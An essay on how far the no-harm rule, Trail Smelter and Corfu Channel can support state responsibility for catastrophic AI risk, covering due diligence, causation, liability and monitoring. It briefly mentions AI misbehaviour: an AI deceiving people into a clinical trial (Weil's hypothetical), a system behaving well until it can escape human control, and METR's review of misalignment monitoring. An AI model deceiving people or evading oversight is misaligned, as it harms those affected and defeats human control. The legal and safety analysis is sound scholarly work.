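# Limits of the Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel analogy for catastrophic AI risk

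## The rule against cross-border harm and its extension to AI

Under customary international law, a state must prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant transboundary harm, which is damage in one state that originates in another. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule. Customary law develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, so it binds governments that have signed no treaty on the subject.

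The rule draws on two rulings. In the Trail Smelter arbitration (1938 and 1941), which concerned fumes drifting from a Canadian smelter into the US state of Washington, the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It required the smelter to stop causing damage. In the Corfu Channel judgment (1949), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court relied on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others.

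Some international lawyers now extend the rule to AI. A model's developer, the company that trains it, works from one country or a few, but the model's failure or misuse could do damage in many more. The hardest case is catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, an irreversible loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Miller (2023) considers a similar extension to pandemics in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, using Trail Smelter to ask what responsibility China might bear for the spread of Covid-19 from Wuhan.

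### A duty of conduct

Whether a state has broken the no-harm rule depends on how it behaved before and during the harm, as McIntyre explains in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*. Harm crossing the state's border is not enough by itself. The rule requires due diligence, which means the state must take the measures reasonably available to it but does not guarantee the result. Under liability without fault, by contrast, someone pays for damage even when nobody broke a rule.

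The fullest modern statement of the rule is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, the body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law for the UN General Assembly. According to the Commission, the care a state owes rises with the hazard, so activities that could cause a disaster call for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement than ordinary ones. A government also has to keep up with changes in technology and science, because precautions that were once reasonable may become inadequate. The benchmark is a "good Government" with the laws and resources to monitor what happens on its territory. The Commission expects more of rich states than of poor ones, but it expects some vigilance from all of them.

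The Commission cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 on whether a government can defend itself by pointing to its own weak laws. The United States complained that Britain had let the Confederacy obtain warships from British yards. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments usually take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal rejected this argument and faulted Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend insufficient laws. The point has some force for AI, where a government with no statute on advanced models cannot simply cite that gap as its excuse.

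The rule also applies when a private company does the damage. After an accident at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating the industry. A claim against a state over harm caused by a private AI developer would likewise have to allege that the state failed to regulate the developer with due diligence.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the conduct expected of states can be uncertain in practice, as McIntyre notes. No court has yet said what due diligence requires of a government whose companies train advanced AI.

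### The 2001 articles on prevention

The Commission turned the general duty into a sequence of procedures:

- **Authorisation.** The state must require its own prior permission for any activity that carries a risk of significant transboundary harm, and for major changes to such an activity. The requirement extends to activities already under way. If an operator breaks the terms, the state must act, and where necessary withdraw the permission.
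- **Assessment.** Before it decides, the state must have an assessment of the possible harm abroad.
- **Notification.** If the assessment shows a risk, the state must send it, with the technical information behind it, to the states likely to be affected. It must then hold off its decision for up to six months while they respond.
- **Consultation.** Any of the states concerned can demand talks about preventive measures. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still go ahead, provided it takes the others' interests into account. The Commission deliberately gave the affected states no veto.

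Where private firms carry out the activity, the government only has to set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it.

A government that followed this sequence for a large AI training run would license the run in advance, commission a study of possible harm abroad, share the study and wait for replies. If the feared harm were a worldwide loss of control, every other state would be "likely to be affected", but none of them could forbid the run.

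Governments don't have to follow this sequence merely because the Commission wrote it down. Pemmaraju, who led the drafting as Special Rapporteur, recounts it in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). The General Assembly only "took note" of the articles, and the International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Their authority therefore depends on how far they match custom. The core duty matches it well, and Maljean-Dubois, writing on climate change, calls that duty's customary status firmly established. Townley (2018), in *The Rise of Risk in International Law*, points out that the ICJ has also held that states must carry out an impact assessment when the risk of environmental harm is great enough. A claimant that relied on some other detail, such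 as the six-month pause, would have to show that this too had become custom.

### Low probability and physical consequences

Two phrases in the articles matter more for AI than the rest. One helps the analogy and the other hurts it.

In article 2, the Commission defines the relevant risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Because probability and magnitude are considered together, a remote chance of disaster can qualify where a remote chance of lesser damage would not. A claimant therefore does not have to show that an AI catastrophe is likely.

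The Commission does not specify a minimum probability. It asks what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so it does not matter that a company underestimated the danger. The state has a continuing duty to find out which activities are dangerous, but it is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

Expert disagreement about AI makes this test awkward to apply. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of human extinction from AI, but argue that states must regulate anyway because the risk is above zero and the harm would be immense. They rely on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. The Commission also drew on that principle when it explained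 the duty to prevent. But a risk above zero cannot be enough under the no-harm rule, because the Commission set its threshold so that states would not owe these duties for virtually every activity. A claimant needs some evidence that the danger is real, even if nobody can quantify it.

Article 1 makes the articles harder to extend to AI, because it limits them to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the cross-border effects of monetary and economic policy, so it required that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality. Its example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes by accident, because that risk comes from the explosive material, but not the risk that somebody later fires the weapons in a war.

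Much of the harm feared from AI is hard to fit under the rule because what crosses the border is information. The resulting harm could still be physical, since a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or that breaks into a foreign power grid, could cause deaths on a huge scale. But the physical properties of data centres and electrical signals do not cause those deaths in the way that sulphur dioxide damages crops, although a lawyer could point out that data centres and signals are physical too.

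Coco and Dias (2024) have a better reply in *'Handle with Care'*, where they argue that the Commission narrowed its articles for practical purposes and left the customary rule wider. They quote an earlier Special Rapporteur, who denied any intention to reduce the topic to ecology or to any other subcategory of the physical uses of territory. That answers the view that the rule is purely environmental, but it does not remove the physical limit. They also cite practice on non-physical loss, including anxiety about potential nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people, and a 1936 treaty under which states must keep certain harmful broadcasts from leaving their territory. These examples show that the physical limit is not inevitable, but they do not quite show that custom covers software. The nuclear example still begins with a physical hazard, and the broadcasting treaty binds only its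 parties and may suggest that they thought a special agreement necessary.

### From fumes to software

Coco and Dias offer the most developed version of the analogy. They treat due diligence as a standard of behaviour within many separate obligations, and they identify two general obligations that apply to AI, one from Corfu Channel and the other the no-harm rule. Lawyers often treat the two as one, but Coco and Dias read them as working differently.

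| | Corfu Channel obligation | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Significant harm, even from lawful activity |
| What the state must have known | It knew, or should have known, of the act | The existence of a risk may be enough |
| When a breach occurs | When the act takes place | When harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate |

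They argue that because AI systems are known to fail in situations they were not trained for, a state that lets companies use a system in such a situation should have known that harm might follow. Their example is a government that allows firms on its territory to use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software was not trained to recognise. The example works because the defect is specific and easy to discover. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model, where a government may know that something could go wrong without knowing what, where or to whom.

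Coco and Dias wrote the chapter in 2021, and most of their examples involve disinformation, data theft and military systems. They also discuss high-stakes uses, and argue that AI controlling power systems, particularly in nuclear facilities, requires the utmost care if there is even the slightest chance of error. They propose precautions including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation.

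The last row of the table is open to dispute, which matters for catastrophic risk because if no breach exists until harm has occurred and compensation has not been paid, a state has a claim only after the catastrophe. The Commission took the more forward-looking view that a threatened state can demand preventive measures even if the activity is lawful, and that a failure to take them can engage state responsibility, the body of law that determines when a state has broken an international obligation and what it then owes. This view was contested during drafting. According to Pemmaraju, the first Special Rapporteur proposed a sentence under which a failure to take preventive steps would not in itself give a right of action. His successor dropped that sentence, but still allowed redress only where the failure had led to harm.

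Later writers have taken up the analogy with varying confidence. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, writes in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* (2025) that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed on their territory. AI agents are systems that act with little human supervision. The Partnership concedes that an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state and may be hard to foresee.

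Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about AI's dangers require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Both have worked on the related problem of cyberattacks. Harold Hongju Koh belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers who, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, have issued statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations and plan to address AI. In a 2017 article that Townley quotes, Beatrice Walton argued that when an attack comes from a private entity and cannot be attributed to a state, the host state should be liable only if it failed to act diligently to prevent it.

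The no-harm rule is attractive because it already exists, binds every state, and does not depend on a particular technology. A government cannot escape it by staying away from a summit or refusing to sign an agreement. A new treaty takes years, and Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* warns that negotiators seeking consensus might weaken standards that already apply. The same article admits that international law's means of enforcement are "notoriously scarce".

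### What a claimant state must show

To turn the rule into a successful claim over AI, a state would have to complete six steps.

1. **Significant harm.** The damage must be more than detectable, though it need not be "serious", and it must be measurable by objective standards. A catastrophe would pass easily. Before one happens, the claimant has only a risk to point to.
2. **A cause.** The claimant must trace the damage to an activity within the other state's territory, jurisdiction or control. This is causation. It is distinct from attribution, the legal step of treating an act or omission as the state's own.
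3. **An omission by the other state.** When a private developer causes the harm, the claimant must identify what the government failed to do: a permit it did not require, perhaps, or a rule it did not enforce.
4. **Knowledge of the risk.** The government must have known of the danger, or be in a position where it should have known. This step has caused trouble before. When the Commission's drafters proposed to presume that a state knows about hazards on its territory, Pemmaraju recalls, developing countries objected. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, at a plant under the control of a company with its headquarters in the United States.
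5. **Available measures.** The claimant must point to something the government could reasonably have done. Luo (2026) suggests one candidate, regulation of the cloud and computing providers on which AI runs, since they can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. The international duty would remain with the state.
6. **A forum.** Some court or tribunal must have the power to hear the case, and the ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The 2001 articles provide for a fact-finding commission at the request of any party to a dispute, but the parties need only consider its report in good faith.

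## Trail Smelter: compensation and proof of cause

In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States won compensation from Canada for damage from smelter fumes. Although the case concerned only one smelter, a few miles from the border, the final award came fifteen years after the first formal complaint.

### The smelter and the award

The smelter stood in a gorge of the Columbia River at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border, according to the official text of the award in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1952). Its owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, built two stacks 409 feet high in 1925 and 1927 and began processing much more zinc and lead. By 1930 the smelter was emitting 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day as sulphur dioxide. The gas travelled down the valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees.

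A farmer, J. H. Stroh, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes had done damage, and paid some farmers. The US government took up the matter in 1927, and in 1931 a joint US-Canadian commission valued all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. After further complaints, the two governments signed a convention in Ottawa in April 1935. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and a three-member tribunal was to decide what it owed for later damage and how the smelter should operate.

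The convention between Canada and the United States makes Trail Smelter a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In it, Canada accepted international responsibility for the damage, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada had failed to regulate the company properly. The convention also required the arbitrators to apply US law alongside international law, and they relied heavily on US Supreme Court decisions about disputes between US states.

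In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage between January 1932 and October 1937, including $16,000 for timber and the rest for other land. It rejected several other claims, including the United States' argument that local businesses had lost sales because the fumes had made their customers poorer. The tribunal considered such losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain" to compensate. Similar reasoning would rule out compensation for much of the damage from a large AI incident. If an AI system shut down a power grid, many of the losses would fall on businesses whose suppliers or customers had lost power.

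In its final award of 1941, the tribunal limited its rule against injury by fumes to serious cases with "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It was less strict about the amount of compensation, accepting an approximate figure based on reasonable inference once a claimant had proved damage.

The tribunal also limited the smelter's hourly emissions according to the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. A recorder stood at Columbia Gardens, about halfway to the border. If it showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. If the air was too still to disperse the gas, the smelter had to stop emitting it altogether. Investigators from either government could inspect the plant, and after 1942 either government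 could ask a panel of scientists to revise the limits.

### Payment after the damage

The payments covered damage that had already happened. Money can make up for a poor crop of alfalfa, but it is little use after a catastrophe. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argued in April 2026 that "legality that activates only after breach arrives too late", because by then the harm may be irreversible. Sayapin wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to anticipate risk, with compulsory advance assessments of high-impact AI systems.

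However, if a state breaks the no-harm rule by failing to regulate a dangerous activity, the breach may come years before any disaster, and a legal response to it could still be in time. Sayapin's objection therefore applies fully only to compensation, which has to wait for damage.

Defenders of compensation can answer that it also deters harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that tort law, the domestic law under which injured people sue for compensation, cannot give a company enough financial incentive to avoid the largest harms.

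Suppose, for illustration, that an AI project has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $1 trillion. If the liable party owns only $3 trillion, victims can recover no more than that. Its expected liability is then 1% of $3 trillion, or $30 billion, which is 3% of the expected loss.

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 billion and would halve the chance of disaster. It would save the world an expected $500 billion but reduce the payer's expected liability by only $15 billion, so a payer who considered only liability would not buy it. If the catastrophe left nobody alive to bring a claim, the expected liability would be zero.

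### Prevention before harm

The Trail Smelter tribunal awarded money and, in 1941, imposed limits designed to stop the gas from reaching Washington in harmful concentrations. A similar regime for AI might require a developer to halt a training run when a test result crossed a set threshold.

The tribunal could design those limits only because the smelter had been polluting the valley for years. In 1938 the arbitrators decided that they did not know enough to set permanent limits, so they ordered a trial period. Scientists tracked the gas with balloons, aircraft and recorders while the smelter kept running, and they tested several sets of restrictions before recommending one. Trial and error cannot find the safe limit for AI if exceeding that limit would mean an irreversible loss of human control. The arbitrators also rejected a US proposal for automatic payments whenever the gas passed a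 certain concentration, because they thought it would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

The general duty of prevention is a better answer, because it applies before any harm occurs or any tribunal meets. The 2001 articles on prevention already call for assessment and authorisation in advance, so part of what Sayapin proposes is not new. But if the host government refuses to test or license a dangerous AI project, it would be difficult to get a ruling in time. The Trail Smelter proceedings took almost six years from the convention to the final award, even though the two governments were friendly and had agreed to arbitrate.

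### Near misses, liability without fault and pooled funds

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts that nobody can sue over human extinction and proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil imagines a system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay compensation for those injuries and punitive damages for deploying a system that deceives people when nobody wanted it to, because a more capable system with the same fault might do far worse.

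The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges. In the invented example, 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe would mean ten expected near misses, and awards of $100 billion each would bring the payer's expected liability up to the full $1 trillion. With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the expected number would be 0.1, and each award would have to be $10 trillion, more than three times what the payer owns.

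We have some reason to fear the lower ratio. Weil notes that a system that better understands its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would give few warnings, so the proposal may be weakest against the most dangerous systems.

In a reply published by LawAI, Weil agrees that existing tort law deters very large harms poorly but argues that changes in doctrine could overcome this. According to Harvard College's notice of a talk by Weil (2026), his framework also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. That would make more money available to victims, up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

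The larger problem is that Weil has companies and domestic courts in mind, whereas the defendant under the no-harm rule is a state. Weil doubts that liability deters governments, because officials respond more to politics than to money. Trail Smelter also offers little support for punitive awards between states. The United States asked for damages for the violation of its sovereignty, but the only loss it listed was the cost of its investigations, and the tribunal awarded nothing on that claim.

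Another proposal would make it easier for the injured state to win. Walton, in *Duties Owed*, treats Trail Smelter as the leading case for liability that arises "simply from an act of harm", whether or not the state did anything wrong. The award gives this reading some support, because the tribunal ordered compensation for future damage even if the smelter obeyed every limit. Walton also points to later practice, such as Liberia's acceptance of liability in 1971 after a Liberian tanker ran aground off Japan.

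But the tribunal made that future compensation depend on a further agreement between the two governments, and Canada had accepted responsibility in advance. Walton also cites the jurist Alain Pellet's contrary view that customary law recognises no such liability outside environmental cases. Walton's argument would not cover most AI developers either, because it concerns state-sponsored cyberattacks and relies on due diligence for purely private ones. Even where liability without fault applied, the payer would still run out of money.

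Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks at arrangements with more than one payer. Under the main treaties on nuclear accidents, the reactor's operator is liable without fault and all claims go to that operator, a technique known as channelling. One of these treaties, the Paris Convention, provides three layers of funding: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states jointly. Tran also considers no-fault funds, such as the international schemes for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines, which could pay victims even in countries with weak courts.

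Tran sees serious obstacles to copying either model for AI. A reactor operator is a large business with a fixed site, but the company that deploys an AI model may be a start-up that could never bear the cost. So many firms contribute to the product that choosing one to carry the liability may be nearly impossible. A publicly backed fund might leave taxpayers with the losses and companies with the profits. Competition between the United States and China also makes any agreement harder to reach.

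Pooled funds are probably the most practical of these proposals for incidents short of catastrophe, because victims could get money without years of litigation. They would help much less after a catastrophe, since the three nuclear layers total €1.5 billion and the damage in the example is $100 trillion. Weil also objects to the American nuclear scheme, which caps what operators owe. He argues that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but that it weakens the incentive to prevent the disaster.

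### Proof of cause

Pooled funds are attractive partly because victims don't have to prove who was at fault. A state that claims reparation under the no-harm rule has to prove that there was a breach and that it caused the damage. The evidence on cause in Trail Smelter was unusually good, but the experts still disagreed.

Both governments had installed recorders that measured sulphur dioxide in the air from 1931 to 1937, and the arbitrators inspected the smelter and the surrounding country. The American experts mainly blamed the fumes for the poor state of the trees, while the Canadian experts mainly blamed insects, disease, drought, bad logging and fire. Witnesses on both sides thought that surface winds carried the gas. But recorders many miles apart often detected it at almost the same time, so the tribunal concluded that it travelled in higher air currents and came down when the morning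 sun disturbed the air. The tribunal could not settle some questions, such as whether any soil erosion near the border came from fires or from the death of trees in the fumes.

Suppose a company in state A trains an AI model, a company in B modifies it, someone in C runs it, and it does serious harm in D. D might not discover that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the small-scale example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a bank login, where the victim may never learn that AI played a part.

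If D did identify the model, A could say that it was safe until the company in B modified it. B could say that the dangerous ability came from the original training, and that the user in C chose to exploit it. C could say that it had no way to distinguish this use of computing power from any other. All three could be telling the truth, and D would have trouble checking their claims because companies in A, B and C would hold the relevant records. The United States didn't have that problem with the smelter, because it could put recorders on its own side of the border.

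Liability can be unclear even in a simpler chain. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives people false health information, the firm's liability is relatively clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Other influences are too indirect for any court to trace. Weil suggests that publishing a powerful model may push a company's rivals into careless releases, yet nobody could plausibly sue that company for what a rival's model did.

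D's complaint against A would also concern something A failed to do. To get compensation, D would have to show that the harm would not have happened if A had tested or licensed the model properly. The Trail Smelter tribunal could estimate what farmers would have grown without the fumes by comparing crop yields inside and outside the affected area. After a worldwide catastrophe, there would be no unaffected area to use for comparison.

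### The 2025 climate opinion

The best answer to the problem of proving cause comes from the law on climate change, which has far more contributors than any AI supply chain. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It was the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Advisory opinions are not binding, unlike judgments, which bind the parties to a case, but lawyers give them considerable weight as statements of the law.

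The Court called the standard of due diligence "stringent" because of the seriousness of the threat. In discussing the climate treaties, it confirmed that a state under a duty of conduct must use all the means at its disposal but need not succeed.

The Court held that the ordinary rules of state responsibility can deal with harm involving several wrongdoers and several victims. An injured state may separately pursue each state that broke its obligations, so no state can escape responsibility by pointing out that others also polluted.

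The Court then said that a state can be responsible for breaking its obligations even if nobody has proved that the breach caused particular damage. To obtain compensation, however, the claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The Court accepted that this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, but held that a claimant could still establish it case by case.

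By analogy, D could answer A's argument that B and C were also to blame. The opinion also helps with timing, because D could complain about A's failure to regulate without waiting for a disaster. That is hard to reconcile with Coco and Dias's view that no breach exists until harm has gone uncompensated.

Compensation would remain much harder to obtain for AI than for climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the global climate wherever it comes from, so scientists can express each country's contribution as a share of the total. Governments supply much of the data, because the UN climate convention requires them to publish inventories of their emissions using comparable methods. The International Court of Justice confirmed that this duty is legally binding. With physical models and long weather records, scientists can estimate how much more likely those emissions made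 a particular heatwave.

No unit measures AI's contribution to harm in the way that tonnes of emissions measure a polluter's. One model may answer a billion questions harmlessly and then help someone make a pathogen, while a model twice its size never causes such harm. An inventory of computing power would show which countries trained the largest models, but not how much each country had contributed to a disaster. If the catastrophe were unprecedented, there would also be no similar past events from which to calculate the odds.

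Tracing harm to its source may be easier with AI than with climate change, because a disaster might come from one identifiable model, as the fumes came from one smelter, and computers can keep a detailed record of what a model did. D would need access to that record. The Trail Smelter tribunal dealt with a similar problem in 1941 by requiring the smelter to preserve its original weather readings and send both governments a monthly summary of its operations. States could likewise require developers and cloud providers to keep logs and hand them over after a serious incident abroad. D could then identify the model and whoever ran it, although it would still have to prove that better regulation in A would have prevented the harm.

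## Corfu Channel: knowledge and enforcement

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had to prove what the Albanian government knew about a minefield, without access to Albania's records. Britain won in 1949 and received compensation in 1996.

### The minefield and the judgment

According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), four British warships left the port of Corfu on 22 October 1946 and sailed north through the strait beside Albania. The Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944 and checked it in early 1945. In Albanian waters, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and a second destroyer, *Volage*, struck another while towing *Saumarez*. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines at the same place, and the evidence showed that they had been laid recently.

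Britain's main argument was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen sailors loading mines at the port of Šibenik shortly before the explosions. The Court considered this too little evidence for so serious a charge, and it never established who laid the mines. Britain won on its fallback argument that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

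The Court refused to presume knowledge from control of territory. Albania's control of its waters did not make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But a state with such control cannot answer a request for an explanation just by saying it did not know. Since a foreign victim can rarely get direct proof from inside another state's borders, the Court also allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

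Albania's behaviour was part of the proof that it knew about the minefield. It had watched the strait closely since May 1946, when a shore battery fired at two British cruisers. After the explosions it protested against the British minesweeping but not against the minefield, and it opened no investigation. The minefield's location was also evidence. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours in waters overlooked by Albanian posts. In January 1949 the experts sailed a blacked-out motor ship past one of the posts on a moonless night. Observers there could see it clearly and heard its engine from 1,800 metres away.

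Albania had warned nobody about the mines. If they had been laid only the night before, there might have been no time for a general notice to shipping. But a lookout reported the warships at about 1 p.m. and the first explosion came just before 3 p.m., so the coastguards had almost two hours to alert the ships. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić, dissenting, objected that nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was then, and that the conduct of a new and inexperienced government proved little.

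### A present fact and a disputed forecast

The judgment is hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk because the duty concerns what a state "knowingly" allows. A minefield already exists, and anyone who sees it knows what it can do, whereas catastrophic AI risk is a forecast on which experts disagree. A government could therefore know everything a company was doing without knowing whether the work was dangerous.

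Governments often don't know what the companies are doing either. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the developer Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend). *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) found the claim probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression of that monitoring.

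In its November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave other states unable to check the estimate.

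The Court's generous approach to circumstantial evidence would help a claimant here, but it would not force anyone to disclose test results. When the Court asked Britain for the naval orders behind the October voyage, Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. A government that kept AI test results secret for national security reasons could ask for the same treatment.

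### "Ought to have known"

A claimant could first question the word "knowingly", which, as a United Nations document points out, appears in the English text of the judgment but not in the authoritative French text. This argument would help little, because the Court spent several pages establishing that Albania did know.

A more promising argument is that a state is responsible for what it ought to have known. The International Law Commission took this approach in its 2001 articles. Costa Rica applies it to cyberspace and considers that a state may breach the duty if it "knows or should have known" of a harmful act and fails to take reasonable action. The Commission is now studying due diligence as a separate topic. One of its members argued in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (2026) that better technology raises the threshold of what a state should know. He also asked for a more robust analysis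 of the standard, which suggests that its content is still unsettled.

In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice applied a similar standard to a risk. It held that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will occur. A state bringing a claim over AI risk needs a rule of this kind. But that duty came from the Genocide Convention, and Kenny (2023), writing on cyber operations, stresses that the Court declined to set a general rule for all duties of prevention.

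A threatened state can also supply the knowledge itself. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2026) describes a 2021 report by government experts on state conduct in cyberspace. The experts counted a state as having knowledge if it was aware of a wrongful act or if someone had notified it in good faith. By analogy, a government worried about a foreign AI project could send the host state a formal note with its evidence, and the host could not later claim ignorance of the note's contents. But the experts were describing a voluntary norm about wrongful acts already under way, so a note about a predicted accident would carry less weight.

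### A duty to monitor

Much of the evidence against Albania came from its own vigilance. A government could draw the wrong lesson from this and avoid looking closely at its AI companies, so that nobody could prove what it knew.

A duty to monitor would remove that advantage. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, argues that states cannot properly prevent cross-border cyber harm unless they monitor the networks and infrastructure on their territory. Okwori accepts that this raises questions about privacy and what poorer states can manage. The proposal also goes further than many governments have agreed to. The 2021 experts did not ask states to monitor all activity on their territory, and Okwori reports that Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom still describe due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary.

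The practical objections are weaker for advanced AI. Monitoring every network would be expensive and intrusive, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and they do it in very large data centres. A government could inspect their safety tests without reading private messages. The states that host these companies are also among those best able to pay for inspectors.

Monitoring would not resolve the disagreement about the forecast. Even with its access, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An inspector can report what a model did in a test, but a government might reasonably be unsure what the result implies about a more capable successor.

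### Warnings and the June 2026 withdrawal

Governments already know a good deal about the dangers of AI in general, but in Corfu Channel the Court required knowledge of a particular minefield. A sailor in 1946 might have known that there were stray mines in the Mediterranean without knowing of the minefield off Albania. The public warnings that Druzin and colleagues collect, some from senior officials, are similarly general. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A British government could hardly claim afterwards to be unaware of the danger, but his warning too concerned AI in general.

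In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

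UNIDIR reads Corfu Channel as requiring both knowledge and a real possibility of action. The withdrawal, which took a company's best models off the market, is strong evidence that the US government can act. Early access to models would also help to prove knowledge. Both points apply mainly to models at or near release. If a model escaped human control during training, a claimant would need other evidence that the government knew of the danger and could have stopped it.

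### Precaution and the right to life

Under the approach Druzin and colleagues propose, a claimant could skip much of this argument about knowledge. They contend that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now extends to existential risks of every kind. They combine it with human rights law, which requires states to take positive steps to protect life.

The main objection is that precaution may bind states only in environmental law, where it developed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact legal contours. Courts have given it limited force even in environmental cases. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which implies that it was not yet fully established there. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, over factories on a river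 between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help to interpret the river treaty but refused to reverse the burden of proof. A state bringing a claim over AI would therefore probably still need evidence.

The right to life is the stronger half of the argument because it binds states well beyond environmental matters. It is usually weaker in cross-border cases, since a state owes human rights duties mainly to people within its own jurisdiction. That limit matters less for a worldwide catastrophe, which would kill the host state's residents, whom it must protect anyway, along with everyone else. The United States is a party to the main treaty on civil and political rights, while China has signed but not ratified it.

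### A ruling about ships

Some lawyers doubt that Corfu Channel supports a general duty. Kenny reads it as a ruling about innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to sail peacefully through certain waters. On this reading, Albania had to warn the ships because a coastal state must not hamper their passage. Due diligence would then be a way of performing an existing obligation, which a claimant would first have to identify. Kenny concludes that no binding duty of due diligence yet exists for cyber operations, because too few states have accepted one as law.

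The judgment's text gives some support to a wider reading. The Court based Albania's obligations on three principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation regarding the use of its territory. Only the second is about ships. UNIDIR notes that the Court later used similar reasoning when it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran. However, Iran also had specific treaty duties to protect diplomats.

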